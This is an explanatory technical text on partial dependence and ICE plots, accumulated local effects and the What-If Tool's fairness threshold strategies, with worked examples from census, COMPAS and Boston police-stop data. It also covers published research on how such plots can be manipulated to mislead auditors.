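The average over n examples is:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rᵢ)

Jerome Friedman introduced the average plot in 2001. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing the separate curves as well and named them individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Suppose a model scores two people 0.2 and 0.6 if they work 30 hours a week, and 0.3 and 0.9 if they work 50. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although one person gains 0.1 and the other 0.3. Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* uses "partial dependence plot" for both the individual curves and the average.

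For a numeric feature, the What-If Tool runs the model at ten equally spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, unless the user sets another range. For a categorical feature, it draws a column for each of the most common values. It makes no plot for images, or for features such as ID numbers whose values are all unique. If the user has loaded two models, both appear on the same chart. An average plot can take a while to compute because the model has to score every example at every point. With 2,000 examples and ten points, one feature requires 20,000 predictions.

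### The feature that never reached the model

Wexler and colleagues describe a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company who wanted to know how different features affected a production regression model (one that predicts a number). The researcher loaded a random sample of 2,000 test examples, edited some by hand, and then looked at the partial dependence plots. For one feature, the plot was flat for every example the researcher checked.

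The researcher had expected this feature to have a significant effect, and so suspected that the model never used it. A bug in the team's code had kept the feature from reaching the model at serving time, and had gone unnoticed for some time. Wexler's launch post mentions a team at Google whose model was ignoring an entire feature because of an undiscovered bug, which is probably the same case.

The bug was a case of serving skew. It showed up in the plots because the researcher was querying the production model. Someone who loaded a separate copy of the model into a notebook might have bypassed the faulty code and seen an ordinary sloping curve.

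The flat lines did not show what was wrong, because a model that had learned to ignore the feature during training would have produced the same lines. The researcher found them suspicious only because he or she knew enough about the problem to expect an effect. A newcomer might have concluded that the feature was unimportant and stopped investigating.

### Capital gains in two models

In the census demonstration, Wexler and colleagues plotted the scores of the neural network and the linear classifier against capital gain on the same chart. The linear classifier's score moved in one direction as capital gain increased. The network's score dipped for small gains, as in the counterfactual example, and was high for large ones. The network had therefore learned to treat a small gain as a sign of low income.

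A linear classifier cannot learn such a dip because it multiplies the gain by a single weight, so every extra dollar moves the score in the same direction. Wexler and colleagues relate the network's behaviour to the 90% of people whose recorded gain is zero, a value the network had essentially learned to ignore.

The chart doesn't show which model is closer to the truth. People with small gains may really have had lower incomes, or the network may have relied too heavily on a few records. To find out, a user could arrange the people in Facets Dive by capital gain and label, and see how many of those with small gains were high earners. *Technical Report* (2019) shows how much these plots depend on the model. The same plotting method produced meaningfully different curves for a random forest, a gradient-boosted model (both built from many decision trees) and a linear regression, all trained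 on the same data.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Suppose a model's prediction is f = x₁x₂, where x₂ is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. The curve for x₁ slopes upwards for the first half and downwards for the second. The average is ½x₁ − ½x₁ = 0, so the average plot is flat even though x₁ affects the prediction for every example.

Goldstein and colleagues produced this effect by training a gradient-boosted model on 1,000 synthetic examples in which one feature had a slope of +5 or −5, depending on the sign of another. In the average plot, the feature seemed hardly to matter, while the individual curves rose or fell steeply.

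Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version in a dataset of Boston house prices. A random forest predicted the median price in each neighbourhood, and the average plot for the age of the homes was largely flat. They then shifted the individual curves to a common starting point and coloured them by the number of rooms. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods where homes had more rooms and to fall where they had fewer. The differences reached about 14% of the range of prices.

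Opposite effects cancelling out cannot explain the flat plots in the production model, because the researcher was looking at individual examples. But someone who used only the What-If Tool's average plot could easily miss such effects, and checking individual curves is slow. Several newer methods look automatically for groups of examples that behave alike. *REPID* (2022) searches for subgroups in which a feature has a similar effect and draws a separate average for each. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives an example from bicycle rentals, where the time of day affects predicted demand differently on working days and days off. *PDPilot*, a visual tool, ranks the plots and clusters the individual curves so that a user can pick out such a group.

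### Combinations that never occur

Both kinds of plot change one feature and keep the others fixed. If a user plots the census model's score against age, the average at age 17 includes predictions for widowers with doctorates. In the guide to scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that correlated features lead to "absurd data points".

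Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed how much this can distort the result. He trained a decision tree on 200 generated examples in which two features, x₁ and x₂, were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². To calculate the average prediction at x₁ = 0.3, the method combines 0.3 with every value of x₂ in the data, although examples with x₁ = 0.3 have an x₂ close to 0.3. The tree's training data contained none of the unrealistic combinations, and the tree badly overestimated the outcome for some of them, so the average plot was much too high at low values of x₁.

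Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because ordinary test data contain almost none of the combinations of feature values that spoiled the plots. Apley trained neural networks on 50 datasets with some noise added to the outcomes. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, close to the maximum possible, but many of their average plots were too inaccurate to be of much use.

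The What-If Tool's partial dependence plots vary one feature at a time and rely on features being unrelated. Wexler and colleagues attribute this weakness to Prospector, an earlier tool for drawing such plots, and say that the What-If Tool, by contrast, lets users analyse several correlated features together. That is true of its charts of the data, but not of its partial dependence plots.

#### Accumulated local effects

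Averaging predictions only over examples whose real value is close to v would instead mix the effects of different features. In Apley's data, raising x₁ from 0.3 to 0.8 should raise the prediction by 0.5, but this average rises by about 1.05 because examples with x₁ near 0.8 also have x₂ near 0.8.

Apley's solution, called accumulated local effects (ALE), measures changes over short distances and adds them up. For age, the method might take only the people between 30 and 35, run the model with each of them aged 30 and then 35, and average the differences. It does the same for every other age interval and adds the averages together:

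ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k. The inner sum covers the nₖ examples in that interval, the outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and c is a constant that centres the curve on zero. Nobody's age changes by more than five years, so the combinations of feature values stay fairly realistic. In Apley's example, x₂² cancels out because it is the same in both terms of each difference, which leaves the correct rise of 0.5.

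ALE is also faster to compute. It needs two predictions per example however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per example for every point on the chart. Apley trained a boosted-tree model on 30,162 census records and drew ALE plots for age, education and working hours in about nine seconds each. Partial dependence plots with 100 points took about nine minutes each and looked nearly identical. Impossible combinations evidently had little effect on those plots, even though the census features are related. For models built from decision trees, *Woodelf++* (2026) describes a faster way to compute partial dependence.

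ALE plots can also hide opposite effects. If x₁ and x₂ in the multiplication example are independent, the positive and negative differences cancel out within each interval and the ALE plot is flat too. ALE plots may also respond too little to changes in the model, which would make them weak evidence of what it does. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) drastically changed trained models and found that ALE plots changed significantly less than partial dependence plots.

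*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared explanation methods by adding up the effects each one gives for the features and checking how well the total reproduced the model's predictions. It proved that partial dependence gives the best possible sum when the features are independent, but not when they are related. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, did best on the real datasets with related features. This test measures how well a method summarises a model as a sum, which may not be what a user looking for a bug needs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises clinical researchers not to use partial dependence on highly correlated features. For other features, it recommends showing individual curves beside the average or drawing separate plots for different groups.

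### Effects between the grid points

Ten equally spaced points between $0 and $100,000 are about $11,100 apart, so the What-If Tool would run the census model with a capital gain of zero, then about $11,100, and nothing in between. If a model lowered the score only for nonzero gains below $10,000, the plot would not show the dip. Wexler and colleagues saw lower scores for small gains, so they probably set a narrower range or had no very large gains among their 500 examples. With a range from $0 to $9,000, the points would be $1,000 apart.

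Spacing the points by deciles instead would not help much with capital gains, because nearly all the deciles are zero. Apley used 500 intervals with roughly equal numbers of people for his census plots. With this feature, that would put about 50 boundaries among the people who reported a gain.

The chart's range can also mislead. In *wit plugin*, an unofficial copy of the code for the TensorBoard version, the tool scans at most 50 examples to calculate feature statistics. If it takes the minimum and maximum from those 50, it could miss a rare extreme. Suppose one person in 200 had a gain near $100,000. A random sample of 50 people would miss all of them about 78% of the time, and the chart would then stop short of those gains.

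### What a flat plot proves

A flat curve for one example shows that the model's output for that example is the same at the ten values tested. The feature may still matter to other examples. If it affects 5% of them, ten examples picked at random will all have flat curves about 60% of the time. A user would have to check 59 examples to bring that chance below 5%. Wexler and colleagues do not say how many examples the researcher inspected, but the bug in the code settled whether the feature mattered to the others.

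A curve can also look flat because the score is close to 0 or 1. Many classifiers add up the evidence on a scale called log-odds and then convert the total into a score. A change in log-odds that raises one score from 0.5 to 0.73 would raise another from 0.001 to only 0.0027, which would be too small to see on most charts. Apley plotted his census results in log-odds, where both changes are the same size.

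As with a hand edit, a slope shows that the model uses the feature, but a flat curve for sex does not rule out that the model uses a proxy such as "Husband". A slope also does not show that changing the feature in real life would change the outcome. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) notes that this causal reading is possible only under a strict condition. Roughly, the other features must account for everything that influences both the plotted feature and the outcome, and the plotted feature must not affect any of those other features.

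### Plots that someone has manipulated

A company with something to hide can change the plot without changing how it treats customers. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) shows how to do this by altering the data used to draw the plot. The method leaves the plotted feature alone and adjusts other features until the average prediction follows the desired shape. In a medical dataset, it could reverse the direction of the curve for age.

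Baniecki and colleagues conclude that more complex models are easier to manipulate, but their results only partly support this. When they tried to move the age curve as far as possible, its scaled distance from the original was 2 for a linear model and 501 for a neural network. However, it was 798 for a single decision tree and only 20 for a random forest, which combines many trees.

Xin and colleagues left the data alone and altered the model. Their version first judges whether a set of feature values looks realistic. If it does, the model gives its normal prediction. If it doesn't, the model gives a false one, chosen to bring the average to a target D:

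g = [D − (1 − λ)ρ] / λ

Here λ is the share of unrealistic combinations at that point on the chart, and ρ is the average prediction for the realistic ones. Suppose an insurer predicts 0.20 claims a year for young drivers and wants the plot to show 0.10. If 80% of the combinations at that age are unrealistic, the insurer can alter the model to predict 0.075 for those while still predicting 0.20 for real young drivers. The plot then shows the average, which is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.10.

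The method worked on about 100,000 French car insurance records, where the driver's age is strongly correlated with years since the driver got a licence. It also worked for age and race in a dataset of 5,836 offenders from Florida, where the correlations are weaker. In simulated data with a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair of features, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions on average.

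Drawing every individual curve exposed the manipulation in the Florida data, but summarising the curves by their 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. Hand edits in the What-If Tool could fail in the same way. If an auditor changes a driver's age from 50 to 19 but leaves driving experience at 30 years, the altered model can detect that the combination is unrealistic and output its false prediction.

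The attack assumes that the auditor cannot read the model's code. It was not a concern for the researcher with the missing feature, who was checking their own company's model. It matters more in insurance, where companies that set prices with tree-based models should, under guidelines for US state regulators, supply plots of how each feature affects the result. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to certify that a model is fair, and recommend a simpler model that people can read directly wherever it performs about as well.

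## Comparing error rates and decision thresholds between groups

The What-If Tool's Performance and Fairness tab compares a model's predictions with the labels for each group, so users can check whether the predictions are right, which a partial dependence plot doesn't show.

### Slicing by one or two features

The user tells the tool which column holds the label and picks a feature to slice by. The tool shows a confusion matrix for each value of that feature, starting with the largest slice. A second menu adds another feature, so the user can slice by sex and race together. Wexler and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that three commercial face classifiers performed worst on darker-skinned women.

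According to Google PAIR's *Adding Non-Input Features To Perform Subgroup Analysis*, a table can include columns that the model does not use, only for slicing. Slicing can therefore reveal differences that editing an example by hand would miss. For instance, if a model ignores sex but adds points for "Husband", editing a person's sex would not change the score, but slicing by sex can reveal the advantage men get.

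The tool shows several measures with each matrix, which Google PAIR's *Understanding Performance Metrics For Classifiers* defines. If TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

The imaginary census model picked out 20 people as high earners and was right about 15 of them. The group had 24 high earners, so the model's precision is 75% (15 of 20) and its recall, also called the true positive rate, is 62.5% (15 of 24). The tool combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.68 here.

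For a model that predicts a number, the tab shows average errors for each slice. The threshold controls work only with binary classifiers.

### ROC curves and the cost ratio

Each slice of a binary classifier's results also has a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every possible threshold. The imaginary model's current threshold is the point with a false positive rate of 6.6% (5 of 76) and a true positive rate of 62.5%. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, because the model finds more high earners but also makes more false positives.

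Changing a group's threshold moves it along its curve without changing the curve. If the women's curve lies below the men's, the model is worse at separating high earners from low earners among women. No threshold for women can then match both of the men's rates, except at the extremes where the model gives everyone the same answer.

To choose a threshold, the user first sets the cost ratio, c, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. The tool looks for the threshold that minimises:

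c × FP + FN

At the default ratio of 1, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, the What-If Tool picks the threshold with the highest accuracy on the loaded data. Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* suggests a ratio such as 0.25 for an early medical test, where missing an illness is worse than an unnecessary follow-up. For a face-recognition door lock, it suggests 3, because letting in a stranger is worse than keeping out the owner.

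If the scores are accurate probabilities, the ratio determines the best threshold. For a person with score s, a "yes" has an average loss of c(1 − s) and a "no" an average loss of s. "Yes" therefore has the lower average loss when s is above c / (1 + c), which is 0.2 for the medical test and 0.75 for the lock. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, includes the simulated bank that inspired the What-If Tool. A repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so the ratio is 7/3 and the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above 70%.

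For the walkthrough's census model, the formula gives thresholds of 0.5 for a ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2. The tool set them at 0.4 and 0.77 using 5,000 test records. Either the scores were not accurate probabilities or chance variation in the records shifted the result. Accuracy was about 82% at both 0.5 and 0.4, so a small change in the data could easily have produced a different threshold.

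### The five threshold strategies

The tab has five buttons for setting thresholds. In this table, g is a group, n is the number of people in it, and t is a threshold:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One t for everybody, chosen to minimise the sum over all groups of c × FP + FN |
| Group thresholds | A separate t for each group, chosen to minimise that group's own c × FP + FN |
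| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / n is the same for every g |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) is the same for every g |
| Equal accuracy | (TP + TN) / n is the same for every g |

Many sets of thresholds can satisfy demographic parity, so the tool also uses the cost ratio to choose among them. It tries about 100 thresholds for one group, in steps of 0.01. For each, it finds the thresholds that bring the other groups closest to the same share of positive predictions. It then keeps the set with the lowest total cost.

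Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness* presents the strategies as the views of five experts advising a mortgage lender. The expert who favours a single threshold also wants the lender to remove gender and its proxies from the data, but the single-threshold button does not do that. The expert who favours group thresholds wants to make up for past bias against women, such as a model's penalty for maternity-leave gaps, but the group-threshold button minimises cost and may raise the threshold for either sex. In the simulated bank, where both groups are equally likely to repay, the most profitable thresholds hold one group to a higher standard.

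#### Which equal opportunity the tool computes

Google's descriptions of equal opportunity conflict. Wexler and colleagues' table of strategies defines it as similar percentages of correct predictions among examples predicted positive, which is precision. But Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who introduced the criterion in 2016, defined it over people whose true label is positive, which is recall. Weinberger first gives the recall version, then describes the precision version when contrasting equal opportunity with equal accuracy.

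Robinson (2019) writes in *Building ML models for everyone*, a Google guide to the tab, that the button ensures "an equal true positive rate across data slices". Wattenberg and colleagues, who include Hardt and two of the tool's creators, give the same definition. True positive rate is another name for recall, so the tool almost certainly equalises recall, and the wording in the table is a mistake. Users can check by pressing the button and seeing whether recall or precision becomes similar across the slices.

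### Two groups of 100 people

Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are truly positive. A perfect classifier has 100% recall and accuracy in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equal accuracy. But it predicts "yes" for 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails demographic parity.

The classifier has to make mistakes to meet demographic parity. If its scores allow a threshold that accepts any chosen number of people, an acceptance rate of 45% in both groups means refusing 15 qualified people in group A and accepting 15 unqualified people in group B. Any shared rate from 30% to 60% produces 30 mistakes in total, so the rate with the lowest total cost depends on the cost ratio between the two kinds of mistake. At a ratio of 2, that rate is 30%, which refuses 30 qualified people in group A. At 0.5, it is 60%, which accepts 30 unqualified people in group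 B.

Now take an imperfect classifier that finds 80% of the positives in each group and wrongly accepts 20% of the negatives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 48 | 24 |
| False positives | 8 | 14 |
| False negatives | 12 | 6 |
| True negatives | 32 | 56 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 86% | 63% |
| Share predicted positive | 56% | 38% |

This classifier also satisfies equal opportunity and equal accuracy, but it would fail the definition in Wexler and colleagues' table.

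Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both hold while false positive rates differ. Suppose the classifier found half the positives in each group and wrongly accepted 10 people in group A and 25 in group B. It would predict "yes" for 40% of each group, but it would wrongly accept 25% of the negatives in group A and 36% in group B.

### Higher accuracy for women in the census data

In the walkthrough, the census model was more accurate for women than for men, but it predicted a high income for only 10% of women, compared with 28% of men. Wexler and colleagues found the same pattern in both of their models. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* warns that comparing rates of correct predictions can lead people to opposite conclusions about the same model. Here, someone might conclude from the accuracy that the model favours women, or from the high-income predictions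 that it favours men.

The accuracy gap mostly reflects how few women in the data earn more than $50,000. In Wexler and colleagues' sample of 500 people, 11% of the women and 29% of the men earned above that amount. A model that predicted that nobody earned more than $50,000 would be 89% accurate for women and 71% accurate for men, a gap of 18 points.

Wexler and colleagues then applied demographic parity. These are the results for one of the two models, with a threshold of about 0.75 for men and below 0.4 for women:

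| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 339 | 161 |
| Predicted high earners | 41 (12%) | 19 (12%) |
| Actual high earners | 97 | 18 |
| High earners the model found | 37 (38%) | 12 (67%) |
| Accuracy | 81% | 92% |

Men and women now receive positive predictions at the same rate, but a high-earning woman is much more likely than a high-earning man to get one. Demographic parity has a similar effect in the simulated bank, where qualified people in one group are less likely to get loans than those in the other, even though the two groups repay equally often.

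In the walkthrough, thresholds of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women achieved demographic parity, with 16% of each sex receiving a positive prediction. Google PAIR asks readers to imagine a bank using the model to approve loans, though it acknowledges that this is unrealistic. A US bank could hardly use those thresholds, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of their sex.

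Whether equal rates are desirable also depends on the groups. Robinson took a model that predicted whether a house would sell for more than $160,000 and split its results by whether the garage was attached. Under demographic parity, the threshold rose to 0.99 for houses with an attached garage and was 0.52 for the others. If buyers pay more for attached garages, those thresholds make the predictions worse without correcting any unfairness.

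### COMPAS and the impossibility results

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants by their predicted risk of reoffending. Courts have used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, according to CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Their figures, treating a medium or high risk score as a positive prediction, were:

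| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The company behind COMPAS replied that similar shares of Black and white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend, so such a score meant about the same thing for both groups.

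Google's *What-If Tool on COMPAS* (2019) reproduces the dispute with a model that imitates COMPAS. Google trained a linear classifier on seven features to predict whether COMPAS had given a person a medium or high score. It then compared the predictions with actual reoffending and sliced the results by race. Accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants and the false negative rate was much higher for white defendants.

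The demonstration shows how to use the tool to find the gap, but it adds little evidence about COMPAS. Google already knew what ProPublica had found and told users where to look. Google's imitation of COMPAS also takes race as an input, though the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask for it, and Google trained and inspected the imitation on the same records.

#### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

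Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the two demands conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. Let p be the share of a group that is truly positive. In a group of n people, the true positives number n × p × recall. Multiplying by (1 − precision) / precision gives the false positives, and dividing those by the n(1 − p) people who are truly negative gives:

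false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If precision and recall are the same in both groups, the false positive rate can differ only because of p. In the groups of 100, with precision and recall both at 80%, the false positive rate would be 30% in group A and 8.6% in group B.

The formula explains only part of the gap in the COMPAS figures. With equal precision and equal recall, the difference in reoffending rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also gave medium or high scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72% against 52%). The formula also leaves open which measure should differ, since precision and false positive rates could both be equal across the groups if recall were lower for Black defendants.

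Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result in 2016 for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share who are truly positive equals the score, in every group.
- Truly positive people have the same average score in every group.
- Truly negative people have the same average score in every group.

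Let x be the average score of the positives and y that of the negatives. The accuracy of the scores in the first condition makes a group's average score equal to p, so:

px + (1 − p)y = p

This rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in every group, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). If the positives averaged 0.8 in both groups, the negatives would average 0.3 in group A and about 0.086 in group B. No choice of thresholds can resolve this conflict, because it is in the scores.

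#### What the buttons equalise

None of the tool's five strategies equalises false positive rates, the measure ProPublica focused on. In the COMPAS demonstration, a positive prediction means a medium or high risk score, so equal opportunity equalises the share of actual reoffenders who get such a score. It does not necessarily equalise the share among people who did not reoffend. A user could work around this by reversing the label and the score, so that "did not reoffend" becomes the positive class. Equal opportunity would then equalise the share of non-reoffenders whom the model rates as low risk.

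Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, offers a stricter criterion called equalized odds, which requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. With one fixed threshold per group, both rates can match only where the groups' ROC curves meet.

### The planted gap in the smile detector

When they launched the What-If Tool, Wexler and colleagues explained that they had deliberately trained Google's smile detector without any examples from one group, to show how the tool could expose the resulting bias. The demonstration uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Google PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* asks users to work out which group was missing.

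Users can slice the photographs by attributes such as hair colour, hats and beards, or by perceived age and gender together. The model receives only the images, so changing an attribute does not affect its score. Google's *What-If Tool Image Smile Detection* (2019) warns that every partial dependence plot is therefore flat. Of these methods, only slicing can link the model's errors to those attributes.

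The demonstration shows that slicing can reveal a gap to users who already know it exists and have a column for the missing group. It does not show how often users would find an unknown gap, or how often they would report one that was due to chance. The notebook version loads 250 photographs. CelebA has 40 attributes, so even if the model treated everyone alike, a user who tested each attribute at the usual 5% significance level could expect about two false alarms.

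CelebA's categories add to the uncertainty. Annotators marked each person as "Young" or not and "Male" or not, and the demonstration treats people not marked "Young" as old and people not marked "Male" as female. A low accuracy for "older women" would therefore apply to people annotators had marked as neither young nor male. Google PAIR warns that these categories do not reflect real human diversity.

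### What "disadvantage" meant in the Boston study

The MIT students who modelled Boston police stops sliced the results by race, compared the confusion matrices at a single threshold, and then tried several of the fairness strategies. They concluded from their equal opportunity analysis that white people had the most advantage, Hispanic people a slight advantage, Black people a slight disadvantage and Asian people a significant disadvantage. Wexler and colleagues quote this conclusion but do not give the rates or thresholds behind it.

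Equal opportunity was designed for predictions that people want, such as approval for a loan. In the students' model, the positive class was being frisked or searched. A high true positive rate for a group means that the model correctly identified most of the people whom officers frisked, which would not benefit those people. If police used the model to choose whom to frisk, its errors would most clearly harm the people it wrongly selected, who are counted in the false positive rate.

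The label also recorded only what the officers did, not whether they had good reason. Suppose officers frisked 60 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another, purely out of prejudice. A model that reproduced every decision would have perfect recall and accuracy for both groups, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and equal accuracy. A demographic parity check would show the difference between 60% and 30%, but not whether prejudice caused it.

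The students' ranking therefore describes how well their model imitated the officers for each group. To establish which group the officers treated unfairly, a researcher would need a different label, such as whether each frisk uncovered a weapon. Even that label would be missing for people the officers never frisked.

### Small slices and sampling error

In the sample of 500 census records, the model found 12 of the 18 high-earning women after Wexler and colleagues applied demographic parity. That is a recall of 67%, but a different sample could easily have produced another figure. If r is the recall and m the number of truly positive people in the slice, the standard error is approximately:

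√[r(1 − r) / m]

For these women, the standard error of recall is 11 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method suited to small samples, runs from about 44% to 84%. Recall is calculated only from the 18 high earners among the 161 women, so a slice can look large enough and still give an unreliable recall.

Slicing by two features at once makes the groups smaller still. Of the 5,000 people in the walkthrough, more than 3,300 were men and more than 4,200 were white. If sex and race were unrelated, there would be at most about 270 women who were not white. If 11% of them were high earners, recall for this group would be calculated from about 30 people, with a margin of error of about 17 points. In a sample of 500, it would be calculated from three people, so one changed prediction would move it by 33 points. Separating Black, Asian and other non-white women would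 leave even fewer people in each slice.

Wexler and colleagues list no confidence intervals among the tab's measures. Google's Fairness Indicators provides them, according to TensorFlow's *Evaluating Models with the Fairness Indicators Dashboard [Beta]*. The thresholds are also uncertain, because the tool fits them to the loaded examples. Rates that match on those examples will usually differ somewhat on new ones, and Google PAIR advises checking a chosen threshold on a larger test set.

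### Groups defined by three or more features

A model can treat every slice in the tab equally and still discriminate. Suppose three yes-or-no features divide people into eight groups of the same size, and a lender's model approves everyone with an even number of "yes" values. Slicing by any one or two of the features shows a 50% approval rate in every slice, but the model approves everyone in four of the eight groups and no one in the other four.

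Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. As in Facets Overview, a user could expose it by adding a combined column, but would first have to suspect the combination. With 14 yes-or-no features, a user could define nearly 4.8 million groups by fixing the values of some features and leaving the rest open.

Kearns and colleagues proposed having an algorithm search for the group with the worst violation. They showed that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, and used ordinary learning algorithms to approximate it. Their measure multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population, so that a large gap in a very small group does not dominate. This reduces the effect of sampling error but also gives less weight to serious harm to such a group.

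### The $50,000 cut-off

Some of the census results depend on where the dataset's creators set the cut-off between high and low earners. Frances Ding and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the cut-off, $50,000, was at about the 76th percentile of income in the data overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. It therefore leaves few positive examples in either group.

If the cut-off were lowered so that 40% of women exceeded it, a program that always answered "no" would be 60% accurate for women, down from 89% at $50,000. The higher accuracy for women might shrink or disappear, although nobody's income had changed. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with incomes in dollars and varied the cut-off. This changed both the measured differences between groups and the effects of methods meant to reduce them. A model's results at $50,000 are weak evidence of how it would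 treat men and women in a loan decision that used another amount.

### Equalising by making one group worse off

Changing thresholds can make groups equal without helping anyone. Suppose a model can reach at most 82% accuracy for men and 92% for women, whatever the threshold. Making accuracy equal would then mean giving wrong answers to at least ten more women in every 100, with no benefit to men. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell made this "levelling down" objection to many fairness methods in 2023. They suggested requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead.

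The objection is weaker when the number of positive decisions is fixed. If a bank can make only 100 loans, refusing someone in one group leaves a loan for someone in another, so equalising the rates transfers a benefit rather than destroying it. Medical diagnosis has no such limit, so missing more illnesses in one group doesn't help the others.

Wattenberg and colleagues argue for equal opportunity because it gives the makers of a scoring system a reason to improve it. If a bank has poor information about one group, its model will make more mistakes about that group's members. Requiring equal opportunity shifts the "burden of uncertainty" from them to the system's makers. This argument works best when worse predictions hurt those makers. A bank loses money on bad loans, but if a hospital equalises its error rates by missing more illnesses, much of the harm falls on its patients.

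A team can also equalise by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* examined lower credit-score thresholds for applicants from low- and moderate-income areas. The lower thresholds gave creditworthy applicants more equal access to loans, but with costs for both lenders and borrowers. The costs to borrowers presumably include defaults by people a higher threshold would have excluded.

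Wexler and colleagues present the threshold controls partly as a way to explore possible changes before altering the model or its training data. A team can learn from the thresholds without deploying them. The gap between the thresholds of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women shows how far apart the model's scores are, and the team can then look for the reason in the features, the labels or the choice of cut-off. Better data or features might improve the ROC curve for the group with more errors, which changing the threshold cannot do.

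## What is known about how practitioners used the tools

In an earlier version of the What-If Tool, moving a threshold immediately rearranged the dots that represented individual examples. Designers usually recommend linking controls and charts this closely, but early users told Wexler and colleagues that the constant movement confused them, and it also slowed the tool down. The team replaced the dots in the threshold tab with confusion matrices and ROC curves, which show how many people a new threshold moves from "no" to "yes" but not which people.

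### The makers' own studies

The team collected comments like these over 15 months of design work. Its main study involved four teams and eight individuals inside the company, all already building TensorFlow models. They first connected a prototype to their own model and data, then explored the model while thinking aloud. They then used the tool in their daily work for two to three weeks, after which the researchers interviewed them.

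Once the What-If Tool was public, Wexler and colleagues held two workshops outside Google. At one, they watched five novices use the tool with their own data. At the other, at Harvard University, more than 70 people tried ready-made demonstrations with suggestions about what to investigate.

The first design of the What-If Tool let people edit an example and rerun the model. The team later added ways to explore a whole dataset and compare groups. Many users in testing had never seen a partial dependence plot or a counterfactual, so the team added on-screen explanations. Users were less interested in seeing inside a model, because that would have required writing code specific to it. Some asked for an automatic search for outliers and for groups on which a model performs badly, and others wanted to add their own fairness criteria. In 2019 the team still listed both requests as future work.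 Testing also led the team to narrow its audience from journalists and activists to people with some experience of machine learning.

The team ran these studies to improve the tool, not to measure how well it worked. Nobody did the same tasks with ordinary code for comparison. In the internal study, 12 teams and individuals used the tool on real models for weeks, but the paper does not include the number who found a fault or gave up. These participants had an easier start than most, since the tool supported their software from the beginning. The survey after the Harvard workshop was optional, so people who had lost interest may not have answered it.

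### Which discoveries get published

The paper describes three uses in detail. Two took place at "a large technology company", probably Google, and uncovered the missing feature and the swapped health measurements. The third was the MIT students' study of Boston police stops, done for a course on information policy.

The two company cases are good evidence that the tool can help people find serious bugs that their usual checks have missed, but they don't show how often it helps. The published cases would look the same whether two of 20 teams that tried the tool had found a serious bug (10%) or two of 2,000 (0.1%).

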